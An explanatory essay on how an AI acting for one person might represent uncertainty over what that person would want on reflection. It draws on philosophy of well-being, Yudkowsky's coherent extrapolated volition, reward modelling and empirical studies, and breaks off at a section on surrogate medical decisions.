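# Representing uncertainty over what a person would want on reflection

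## What does it mean to ask what a person would want on reflection?

What a person would want on reflection is what they would want if they knew more, had thought for longer, or had sorted out the conflicts among their own wishes. Philosophers use the idea to explain what it is for something to be good for someone. Some AI researchers have proposed it as a target for AI systems, because people often ask for things because of a mistake, and a system that follows such a request literally will act on that mistake. But there are often several plausible answers to what the same person would want on reflection. An AI acting for that person then needs a way to describe the range of answers and decide what to do without knowing which is right.

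### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) described a man called Fred who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses it is in box A, and asks a helper for box A. The helper knows the diamond is in box B.

Fred says he wants box A, and he would choose it if someone put both boxes in front of him. If he knew where the diamond was, he would want box B. What Fred says and what he chooses agree in this case, but the two can differ. For example, many people say they want to read more and then spend the evening on their phones.

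Yudkowsky gave several reasons why giving Fred box A seems unhelpful. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and he will predictably wish he had taken the other box. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he would have picked box B if he had known the diamond was there. These reasons all favor box B here, so it hardly matters which is most important. It does matter in other cases. For example, a drug that made Fred content with an empty box would prevent his disappointment and regret, but he would still not have the diamond.

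Knowing that Fred would want box B also doesn't settle what the helper should do. The helper could tell him the diamond is in B, open both boxes, hand over B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn from it. These options treat Fred very differently, though all of them assume he would want B.

### Preferences, procedures and answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone prefers X to Y. Economists often infer preferences from choices and call them revealed preferences. Asking people directly gives stated preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out weaknesses in both. People choose with limited time and knowledge, and when asked what they want, they may answer less than truthfully or be influenced by the wording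 of the question.

Choices also depend on both what a person wants and what they believe. Fred would reach for box A if he wanted the diamond and wrongly believed it was there, but he would also reach for it if he wanted an empty box and correctly believed A was empty. Franklin and colleagues cite a related formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that nobody can infer both a person's rationality and their preferences from behaviour alone without some assumptions about what counts as reasoning well.

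An *idealization procedure* is a rule for getting from a person as they are to a version of them who knows more, thinks longer or is more consistent. Such a rule takes us from the Fred who asks for box A to the Fred who would want box B. A *reflective answer* is what the person would want after one run of the procedure. Yudkowsky calls the procedure a "dynamic" and its output a "volition". Some idealization procedures are bad, such as Yudkowsky's example of a rule that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

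More sensible procedures differ in what they change about the person. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, distinguishes three kinds of change. The first is knowledge. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has none, so you bring the lemonade they would have asked for had they looked inside. The second is exposure to arguments, as when someone who wants revenge on a rival family gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. The third is self-knowledge. Someone campaigning to outlaw green shoes believes their motives are kind, but would drop the campaign if they saw how much bitterness lay behind it.

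It is harder to work out what a person would want on reflection when the procedure has to settle which of their feelings count. Franklin and colleagues note that the usual conditions for reflection (full information, calm, plenty of time) are themselves preferences about preferences, and that some people feel their truest wishes emerge when they are not calm. A procedure that assumes calm discounts those wishes from the start.

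### Ideal advisers

The question has its philosophical background in the debate about well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. Desire theories hold that people do well when they get what they want, but people can want things out of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood and can now stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of life outside, so it is hard to treat his choice as good evidence about which life would be best for him. Cases like this lead desire theorists to focus on informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew the facts. Richard Brandt used roughly this test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant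 information.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) starts with an actual person, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, who has complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons faultlessly about means and ends. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place, not on what A+ wants for himself. This is because A+ already has all the information and has no use for more, even though A may need it badly.

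Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even knowing how little Lonnie will enjoy them. On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's approval only reflects those facts. That seems useful for an AI, which in a case like this can look for signs of dehydration without having to simulate an all-knowing Lonnie. But Railton also saw that giving a person all that information may disturb the wishes one is trying to measure, and he allowed that A+ might find several different sets of wants for A equally appealing.

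Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the account can meet all of its own goals. Even if we know what a person would want on reflection, acting on it may not benefit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire theory of well-being has to count only the satisfaction of desires that people actually have. On such a theory, giving people something they would want if informed, but do not want now, does them no good yet.

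Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) uses the adviser in a larger argument about morality. Overton (1996), reviewing a companion paper, explains why Smith treats the better self as an adviser rather than an example to copy. My better self stays calm where I am tense, so he may do things I am too tense to manage. I do better to ask him what someone with my hang-ups should do.

Smith went further than Railton, claiming that fully rational people would all converge on the same basic desires. If he were right, perfect reflection would leave each person with a single set of basic desires, and any remaining range would be due to imperfect reflection. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replied that Smith had not justified the claim. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now agrees that the book's argument for it fails, although he still defends the objectivity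 of morality with a different argument that starts from what it is to be an agent. An AI therefore cannot assume that reflection would lead to a single answer, although the failure of an argument for convergence does not show that people's reflective answers diverge.

### From humankind to one person

LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate about AI alignment, lists Railton's theory among the closest academic antecedents of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky approached the idea as an engineering question. He asked what an AI far more capable than any human should do if its builders could give it any goal. In 2004 he proposed that it should follow the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes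 would then agree.

"Extrapolated" refers to the idealization and "coherent" to the agreement. Agreement depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. In Arbital's example, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose on reflection, but leave alone the choice of pizza toppings, on which people might never agree. Yudkowsky meant the scheme as a starting point, which could later be replaced by something better, chosen according to humanity's extrapolated wishes.

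This report considers only one person and an AI that acts on that person's behalf, so it doesn't need to address agreement across humankind. The difficulties Yudkowsky found in working out what a single person would want still apply. He offered three measures for them, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace, but they have remained useful.

### Spread, muddle and distance

*Spread* is the range of reflective answers, with a probability or weight on each. There is spread if you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, but not if you will predictably want one or predictably not want one. Yudkowsky let the 30% come from physical randomness, from facts that are settled but unknown, or from calculations too large to carry out. These call for different responses, since an assistant can sometimes look up an unknown fact but can do nothing about a random one. Idealization can reduce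 or increase spread. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person, but someone unsure what sort of person to become may carry that doubt into thousands of other decisions.

*Muddle* is conflict within a person's wishes, so that they would object whichever option they got. For example, someone might not want a banana if they were given one tomorrow, but complain indignantly that they wanted one if they weren't. Muddle differs from spread, where some option would satisfy the person and the difficulty is knowing which. With muddle there may be no such option, and a better forecast would not create one. Arbital's case of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions is similar, because whichever topping the diner gets, they would have preferred another.

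*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a reflective answer to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. They would presumably agree at once if shown the simpler plan, so the distance is short. At medium distance, the person would need a good deal of education and argument before the answer looked obvious. At long distance, they would find the answer incomprehensible, which is worse than finding it outrageous because they couldn't even argue with it.

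The three measures can vary independently. A forecast may be nearly certain and still be at a great distance, meaning that it would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. Two answers may also both be easy to explain even though nobody can tell which one the person would reach. Yudkowsky attached rules for action to these measures, mostly rules of caution, which matter once the AI has to decide whether to act.

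### Putting numbers on a range

If we assign a probability to each answer, we can calculate how good a choice is on average. Suppose a banana is worth 10 points to you if you turn out to want it and −2 if you do not, and there is a 30% chance that you will want it. The *probability-weighted average* multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results, which gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.6. Going without is worth 0, so taking the banana is better on average, even though you probably will not want it.

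*Variance* measures how widely the values scatter around their average. It is the average of the squared differences between each value and that average, weighted by the same probabilities. The differences here are 8.4 and −3.6, so the variance is about 30. A snack certain to be worth 1.6 points would have the same average and a variance of zero. An unknown fact and a coin toss can produce the same variance, so the source of the scatter can't be determined from the variance alone.

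AI developers mostly get their numbers about what people want from a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements to score an AI's outputs. People find it hard to give an answer a mark out of ten consistently, so developers usually show them two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person picks A is

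1 / (1 + e^(b − a)),

where e is the constant 2.718. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives A about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to every score changes nothing.

Training works backwards from people's choices to the scores. The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores, and the formula converts each pair of scores into a probability for the choice the person made. Where that probability is low, training adjusts the model to raise the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that nobody has judged, and developers can then train an AI to produce answers that score well.

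This process relies entirely on choices, and Fred chose box A because of a mistaken guess about the diamond. If the people who compare answers make the same mistake, the reward model will learn to favour box A, and more comparisons of the same kind will only make it more confident. A single score also cannot show whether a 73% preference came from people who disagree with each other or from one person who keeps changing their mind.

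### Mara's job offer

Fred's case is simpler than most real requests because it has one missing fact and one obvious answer. Suppose an AI assistant handles mail for a user named Mara, who receives a job offer from abroad that expires tonight. If Mara thought it through, she might put her career first, decide that living near her family matters more to her, or conclude that leaving her sick father would be seriously wrong.

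Even if the assistant looked up the salary and the flight times, all three possibilities would remain. They also differ in kind. The career and family answers disagree about which life Mara would rather have, while the answer about her father treats leaving as something she must not do, however much she would enjoy the job. It is far from clear how to put that answer on a common scale with the other two.

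There may also be muddle, if Mara would reproach herself for going and resent having stayed. The distance looks short, since she would probably recognise any of the three as something she might come to think. That makes the assistant's position harder, because none of them is strange enough to dismiss. The assistant also can't stay neutral by leaving the message alone, because if nobody replies tonight, the offer lapses and Mara stays where she is.

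## Why does reflection give several answers instead of one?

When Mara's assistant tries to work out what she would want to do about the job abroad, it could end up with several answers for four reasons. It may know too little about her. Her conclusion may depend on whom she happens to talk to tonight, and in what order. "Thinking it through" can mean several things, which may lead to different conclusions. And Mara may want things she cannot have together.

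Some of the spread in answers is *reducible uncertainty*, which more evidence about the person would remove. The rest is *irreducible spread*, which would remain however much anyone knew about the person today.

Suppose for simplicity that Mara will want either to stay or to go, and that much depends on whether she regretted her last move. If she did, the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that she will want to stay. If she didn't, the chance is 30%. If she is equally likely to have regretted it or not, the overall chance that she will want to stay is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If the assistant then finds an old email in which Mara calls that move the worst mistake of her life, the chance rises to 80%. But if the other 20% depends on which of her friends picks up the phone tonight, the assistant can't remove that uncertainty by reading more of her email.

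### What the assistant does not know about Mara

Some of the uncertainty is about ordinary facts. The assistant may not know how ill Mara's father is, whether a brother lives nearby, or whether she has been applying for jobs abroad for years. It can look these things up or ask.

Watching Mara for longer would not be enough to settle what she wants, because behaviour alone does not determine a person's wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by modelling a person as two parts. A *reward function* scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A *planner* turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two parts produce together. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them,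 so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any set of wants. For example, the planner could ignore the person's wants and produce the same behaviour regardless.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which she might do whether she wants to win or lose. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the cards. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has decided from his manner that he does have them.

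Preferring the simplest explanation, as most people would suggest, does not single out a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. For Mara, these include that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does, that at every moment she wants exactly what she is doing, and that she wants the reverse of everything she does and is perfectly bad at getting it. All three need little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account, in which Mara loves her father, likes her work and dithers over big decisions, also needs a great deal of detail about what counts as dithering. They argue informally that sensible accounts need this extra detail, without proving it. But they do prove, for any reasonable programming language,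 that each sensible account has a counterpart of about the same length, with the opposite wants and the opposite planner.

Observing the person more would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Observers have to bring their own assumptions about how people reason, and we all do. If Mara writes that she was too scared to take a job last year, we assume that fear kept her from something she wanted. Given sensible assumptions like this, an assistant can still use Mara's emails and answers to questions to narrow the range a lot, but more data from her won't show whether those assumptions are right.

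### Chance and the order of events

Suppose the assistant knew everything about Mara as of six o'clock this evening. At seven, her sister might call and talk about hospital visits, or a former colleague might call and say how good the new team is. Either conversation could affect how she thinks about everything afterwards.

In the 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone whose girlfriend, Suzy, loves the Stoics. He starts reading Seneca and spending time with her libertarian friends. With a different girlfriend, he might have ended up with different values. Carlsmith suspects that the result of idealized reflection could also depend on circumstances like these. Two copies of a person might end up disagreeing because they read the same books in a different order.

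Some evidence suggests that considered judgements shift like this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig, who found that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer.

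In a harder test, published in 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley, but one other person will die as a result. Participants saw the versions in different orders, and the order affected the philosophers' judgements at least as much as those of the other academics. The effect was no smaller when the experimenters made people wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion. A short pause over an artificial dilemma is very different from months of thought about a sick father, so we can't conclude that order effects would survive longer reflection. But training and a little extra care don't seem to be enough to remove them.

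Franklin and colleagues point out that people also want to be consistent. If Mara noticed that her view depended on who called first, she might reconsider it. She would then have to choose between the two views, and her choice might also depend on the order in which she reconsidered them.

More evidence about Mara removes little of this. The assistant might learn from her calendar that her sister always calls on Thursdays, and so predict which conversation she will have. That would help it forecast what she will say tomorrow morning, but it would not show that her answer after talking to her sister is a better guide to what she wants than the answer she would have reached after talking to her colleague.

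### Which way of thinking it through?

Carlsmith's main argument is that we don't know what reflection is. So far I have assumed that we do, and that we only lack some facts about how it would go. He had held, as something like his best guess about ethics, that value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. The essay argues that reflection can't provide the single authoritative standard people hope for unless we make some strong assumptions about how it turns out.

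He starts with a robot called Clippy, whose program has a slot containing the goal "maximize paperclips". You could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check the slot to see whether its goal had changed. People have no such "utility function slot". Their beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to turn the tangle into something as definite as Clippy's goal. So you can't test a procedure by asking whether it preserved the person's true values, because on this view those values are whatever the procedure produces. Yet some procedures are clearly bad, like the one that replaces Fred with a potted plant.

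A version of a person who knew everything relevant would be very strange and extremely distant from the present person, so full information is a less safe procedure than it sounds. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that he can't explain to the present Joe. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, Joe would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

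The same doubt arises without galaxy-sized brains. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Should your idealized self read it? You might call the change brainwashing now, but you would call it an insight after reading the book. One possible test is whether the method of persuasion would work for any message. A pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything is a suspicious source of values. But the test would also flag people's attachment to whatever town they grew up in, which few of us would call brainwashing. And it would miss a message that might hijack someone's mind because of what it says.

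One way to choose a procedure is to do so without consulting the person's attitudes, and full information is again the best candidate. It corrects mistakes like Fred's about the diamond and leaves nothing more to learn about the world. But no fact determines how much weight Mara should give her career against her father. Carlsmith argues that if you can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, you can't work it out from all of them either. Something else has to settle it, such as a calm hour, a vivid imagination, or a debate among thousands of copies of Mara that ends in a vote, and each of these already assumes a view about what matters.

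Letting Mara's actual attitudes choose the procedure instead may not settle the matter, because she may be torn about that as well, trusting lists of pros and cons on some days and her gut on others. Carlsmith compares this to a divided group trying to choose the best voting method by using the best voting method to vote on it. It is also unclear why her wishes about how to decide should overrule her other wishes. If she feels spiteful towards a colleague and wishes she didn't, the spite and the wish are both just desires. And if her current opinion determines what counts as good reflection, she cannot be wrong about it. That seems too generous, since some people would choose a procedure that locked in their present beliefs before they had learned anything.

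We can't settle on a procedure by asking which one a wiser Mara would choose, because we would need a procedure to work out what a wiser Mara would be like. Requiring that people endorse a procedure after going through it is too weak a test, because victims of effective brainwashing would also endorse what was done to them. Checking every step with a further round of reflection doesn't help either, because we have no clear reason to have ten copies of Mara spend a thousand years on each step rather than use a hundred copies, or a billion years.

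Carlsmith suggests that we can still use reflection by treating our idealized selves as advisers, whom we can trust to different degrees. He also thinks some choices about what to value create an answer that wasn't there before. He allows that having several answers may be tolerable. Some people are bald even though nobody can say how many hairs it takes not to be bald. Similarly, if none of your plausible idealized selves want to spend their lives eating bricks, then doing so would be a mistake for you.

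Evidence can narrow this part of the spread. The assistant can learn that Mara regrets hurried decisions, or that she always wants to hear her sister's opinion, and drop procedures she would reject. But if Carlsmith is right, there will eventually be nothing more to find out, because Mara hasn't yet decided what kind of person to be. If the assistant picked one answer at that point, it would be making that decision for her.

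### Can anyone be fully informed?

Other philosophers have doubted that the idea of a fully informed self makes sense. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable because of what it takes to compare whole lives. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary on LessWrong, Gwern describes two kinds of adviser that Sobel considered. The first lives through each possible life in turn and remembers them all. It would start the later lives with memories that nobody actually living them would have, so it wouldn't experience them in the same way. The second forgets each life before starting the next. It would experience each life properly, but its verdicts at different times might disagree, and it isn't clear which should count.

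Connie Rosati published a related argument in 1995, which Kurt Norlin explained with ice cream in a review that year. You can compare licorice with peach because eating one flavour doesn't change your tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness" also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so much between them that it would have no character of its own with which to prefer one. Similarly, Mara would probably come to care about different things if she spent three years nursing her father than if she spent them running an office abroad.

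Rosati also doubted that people would always care what their fully informed selves wanted. Suppose Mara lacked empathy. Her fully informed self would need empathy to understand how her bluntness hurts her friends, and so might want her to be kinder. But Mara might care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate would care about an imaginary self who loves it.

Norlin replied that Rosati had raised awkward problems for the ideal adviser without proving that there couldn't be one. He also noted that her arguments apply only to advisers who know everything. An adviser who knew only as much as the actual person could know might escape them. Accepting that limit seems worthwhile for an AI, which could not build an all-knowing adviser anyway.

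Gwern describes a similar reply to Sobel in a 2006 thesis by Stephen Campbell, who would have the adviser compare lives two at a time and use a points system to break ties and cycles. The resulting ranking would be accurate but not perfectly precise. A commenter on Gwern's summary went further and suggested that if some well-informed versions of you recommend life A and others recommend life B, the two lives may be incomparable. I find these replies convincing, but they defend the idea of an informed self by giving up on a single exact answer, so anyone who accepts them should expect reflection to give a range of answers.

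Information can also leave a choice open even if the adviser is perfectly coherent. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion. The facts permit the conversion but don't require it, so another equally informed self might never have converted. The convert wants his actual self to follow him, but the actual self has no good reason to.

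David Enoch questions why anyone would idealize desires in the first place. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes his example of a watch. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and a new battery would improve nothing. Enoch thinks that people who say our desires make things good for us are in the same position as someone whose watch determines the time. They can explain why informed desires are better only by admitting that there is an independent truth for those desires to track.

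Sobel answered by returning to the example of ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, you clean their palate between tastings and vary the order so that they know what each flavour is really like. You don't need a correct answer in mind beforehand. Sobel argued that informed desires likewise deserve more weight because they respond to what the options are actually like. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

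This dispute affects how an assistant should interpret disagreement among Mara's reflective answers. If there is an independent truth about what is good for her, at least some of the conflicting answers are mistaken, and better reflection should make them converge. If her reflective answers are what make something good for her, they may all be equally correct. Sobel's defence suggests that, in either case, the assistant can usefully help Mara get an accurate picture of the job and the city. But his tasting procedure works well because ice cream doesn't change the taster. The job could change Mara, so the procedure is a better guide to whether she would enjoy the office than to whether she should become the person who works there.

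### Conflict within Mara

Even with a settled procedure, a fixed order and every relevant fact, Mara could still get several answers because she wants several things. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a person whose holiday preferences run in a circle, like those of the diner choosing a pizza topping. The person's health-conscious side prefers the beach to the mountains, their adventurous side prefers the mountains to a cultural trip, and their intellectual side prefers the cultural trip to the beach. A group's majority votes can form the same kind of circle when it has three options.

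Leibo and colleagues think people normally cope with conflicting preferences because the situation brings out one side of them. A person who belongs both to a whisky club and to a group that forbids alcohol can prefer smoky whiskies at the club and refuse all whisky elsewhere. The group disapproves of every brand equally, so its disapproval doesn't help decide which whisky is best, and there is no obvious scale for weighing it against the club's advice.

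Mara, for example, might want the job when she is at her desk and want to stay when she is at her parents' kitchen table. This could be ordinary spread or muddle. With more evidence, the assistant could tell which, and it might discover a misunderstanding, for example if her father has been urging her to go. If the conflict is real, learning more about Mara will make it clearer but won't resolve it.

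### Is there a hidden goal to discover?

If people are like this, the search for a single answer may be misguided. Leibo and colleagues object to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition because it suggests that all moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses our best selves would reject. They think societies hold together without any deep shared goal, through laws, norms and other ways of managing conflict. They see looking for a hidden shared goal as a distraction that may end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

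This objection is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, whose scheme was meant to leave alone the questions on which people would still disagree. It is also mainly about groups, but Leibo and colleagues have a similar view of individuals. They think we get most of our preferences from the people around us. People hear sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music or electronic dance music at home, notice that they have often enjoyed it, and conclude that they are the kind of person who likes it. Leibo and colleagues model this as completing patterns from memory, much as a language model continues a text, with no single quantity that the person is trying to maximize.

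Leibo and colleagues think that their theory and theories based on reward can both explain the evidence, but that theirs is simpler. They argue in part that a powerful enough pattern-completer could imitate someone who maximizes a goal. That may be true, but it shows only that we could describe Mara without mentioning stable goals, not that she has none.

Even if they are right about her, much of the case for reflection still holds. Fred still picked the wrong box, and that is a mistake even if he has no hidden life goal. The assistant can ask what Mara would conclude under various sensible conditions without assuming that every answer is an estimate of the same hidden preference. Their objection does more to weaken the claim that enough data must eventually narrow the answers to one. It also makes the procedure more important, because if other people form our preferences, then anyone who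 is with Mara while she reflects, including an AI, helps to form hers.

### Where the answers may agree

The most encouraging reply is that reflective answers may differ in theory and still agree on most practical matters. *CEV*, a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's proposal, compares a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a utilitarian and an extreme libertarian. Their ideology predicts very little about whether they are polite to their neighbours, more about how they vote and give to charity, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had the power. The post raises the concern that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the more those wishes will diverge.

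That comparison relies on stereotypes rather than data, and a commenter pointed out that everyday life may make people behave alike without making them value the same things. Still, the pattern seems plausible for one person too. A career-minded Mara, a family-minded Mara and a Mara who feels bound to her father would probably all want to know that the offer expires tonight. They would all want any reply to be courteous, and most likely they would all welcome another week to think. The assistant can be fairly confident about these preferences without knowing which Mara is right. It can be much less confident about whether she should take the job, a decision that would change her life far more than the wording of an email.

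## How can the range be estimated for a real person?

Because Mara's assistant can't put her through an idealization procedure, it can either help her reflect and see what she concludes, or use what it knows about her to predict what she would conclude. Helping her reflect gives more direct evidence, but it takes up her evening, yields one answer where there might have been several, and may change that answer. Prediction can yield as many answers as the assistant likes, but they may bear little resemblance to what Mara would conclude.

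### Helping the person reflect

People who face an unfamiliar question often work out what they prefer while answering it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system based on this idea, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. A language model talks someone through what they mean by a value, then uses the conversation to judge new cases. In the larger of the paper's two studies, the value was respect, and participants judged whether a software agent was respectful as it picked apples on a small grid, parts of which belonged to other agents.

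The system describes each recorded episode with a list of numbers, sorts similar episodes into clusters, and picks the episode nearest the middle of each cluster, so that a few examples cover very different kinds of behaviour. The participant says what is respectful or disrespectful about each example. From these critiques, a language model generates a hypothesis about what the participant is paying attention to, along with alternatives they might have overlooked. If someone has only mentioned trespassing, the alternatives might include whether the agent cleared up garbage before taking apples. The participant explains why these things do or don't matter to them. If this changes their idea of respect, they critique the examples again.

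Once the participant's view has settled, the system looks for episodes it can't yet classify. The language model reads the whole conversation and a new episode, and gives a probability p(1) that the participant would call it respectful and a probability p(0) that they would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p(1) − p(0)|.

U is 0.2 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.9 when they are 0.55 and 0.45. The system asks about the episode with the largest U, adds the participant's explanation to the conversation, and in principle repeats this until the largest U falls below a threshold. It then gives each new episode the more probable label.

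With 21 participants, the system reached 68% balanced accuracy, compared with 59% for a version that collected critiques without the reflective dialogue. Always giving the more common label would score 50% on this measure. In the second study, nine participants judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. That 12-point gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 points. All the participants came from one university, and the language model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

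In the apple study, the reflective system learned from only four examples per person and still beat a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels, which scored 59%. But in the car study, the same kind of network, also trained on 30 labels, reached 79% and easily beat the reflective system. So if the assistant can ask someone 30 similar questions, it may do better to just ask them. Nobody can ask Mara about 30 similar job offers, so her case is more like the ones where reflection helped.

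A more serious problem for our purposes is that participants labelled the test episodes only after the dialogue. The dialogue may have helped the system learn what people already thought, or it may have moved people towards the ideas the system suggested. The interviews point to some of both. Several participants said the suggested alternatives had made them revise their definition of respect, while at least one kept their original view.

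Blair and colleagues also limited everyone to one round of each loop to save time. Seven of the 21 participants in the apple study went back over their examples, as did one of the nine in the car study. A dialogue took 16 to 18 minutes on average. We don't know whether people's views would have kept changing in a second or third round. Each participant reflected only once, which gives one reflective answer and little information about the spread. An assistant could keep the probabilities instead of reducing them to a label, but a 0.55 might mean that the model doesn't capture Mara's views well, or that Mara is torn.

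### Simulating a particular person

The assistant could instead ask a language model to answer as Mara. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, since revised using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the main questions again. The researchers gave the model what they knew about one person, except that person's answers to the target questions, and had it answer as them. The table shows how often the answers matched on a long-running American survey of social attitudes.

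| Basis for the prediction | Matches with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Both, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, race and politics was thus barely better than guessing the most popular answer. With the interview and surveys together, the simulation matched people's answers about 92% as often as people matched their own. With a random 80% of the transcript deleted, the interview-only simulation still scored 67.1%.

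How often people agree with their own earlier answers is a useful benchmark for a predictor's accuracy, though it isn't a strict ceiling. Suppose someone gives one answer 80% of the time and another answer 20% of the time. Two of their answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a predictor that always gives the usual answer will be right 80% of the time. However, it will never predict the other answer, which we need to know about to estimate the range.

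The results were worse for choices with money at stake. In the economic games, simulations with all the interview and survey data came no closer to people's choices than a predictor that gave everyone the average choice. This is worrying because Mara's decision about the job has real consequences. All of these tests also concern what people say or do now, so we can't tell from them whether a simulation could predict what Mara would want after a month of thought.

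Mara's past decisions are evidence too. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that people reveal more about their trade-offs when they choose without knowing the facts for sure. Suppose Mara has to decide whether to fly home each time her father has a bad night. Let c be how bad she considers an unnecessary trip, and 1 − c how bad she considers staying away during a real emergency. Her best policy is to fly whenever the probability of an emergency is at least c. If she flies at 25% but not at 15%, then c is about 0.2, and she regards missing an emergency as about four times as bad as a wasted trip. If the doctors had always been certain, she would have flown to every emergency and to no false alarms, whatever her value of c. The method needs more decisions when few of them fall near her threshold. It also assumes that the observer knows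 what probabilities she faced and roughly how she reasons, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants still applies.

### How well do relatives predict a patient's wishes?

Doctors have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. When a patient is too ill to decide, they ask a relative or another surrogate to make the choice the patient would have made if able. This is a modest idealization procedure, since it hypothetically restores the patient's capacity to decide and changes nothing else about them.

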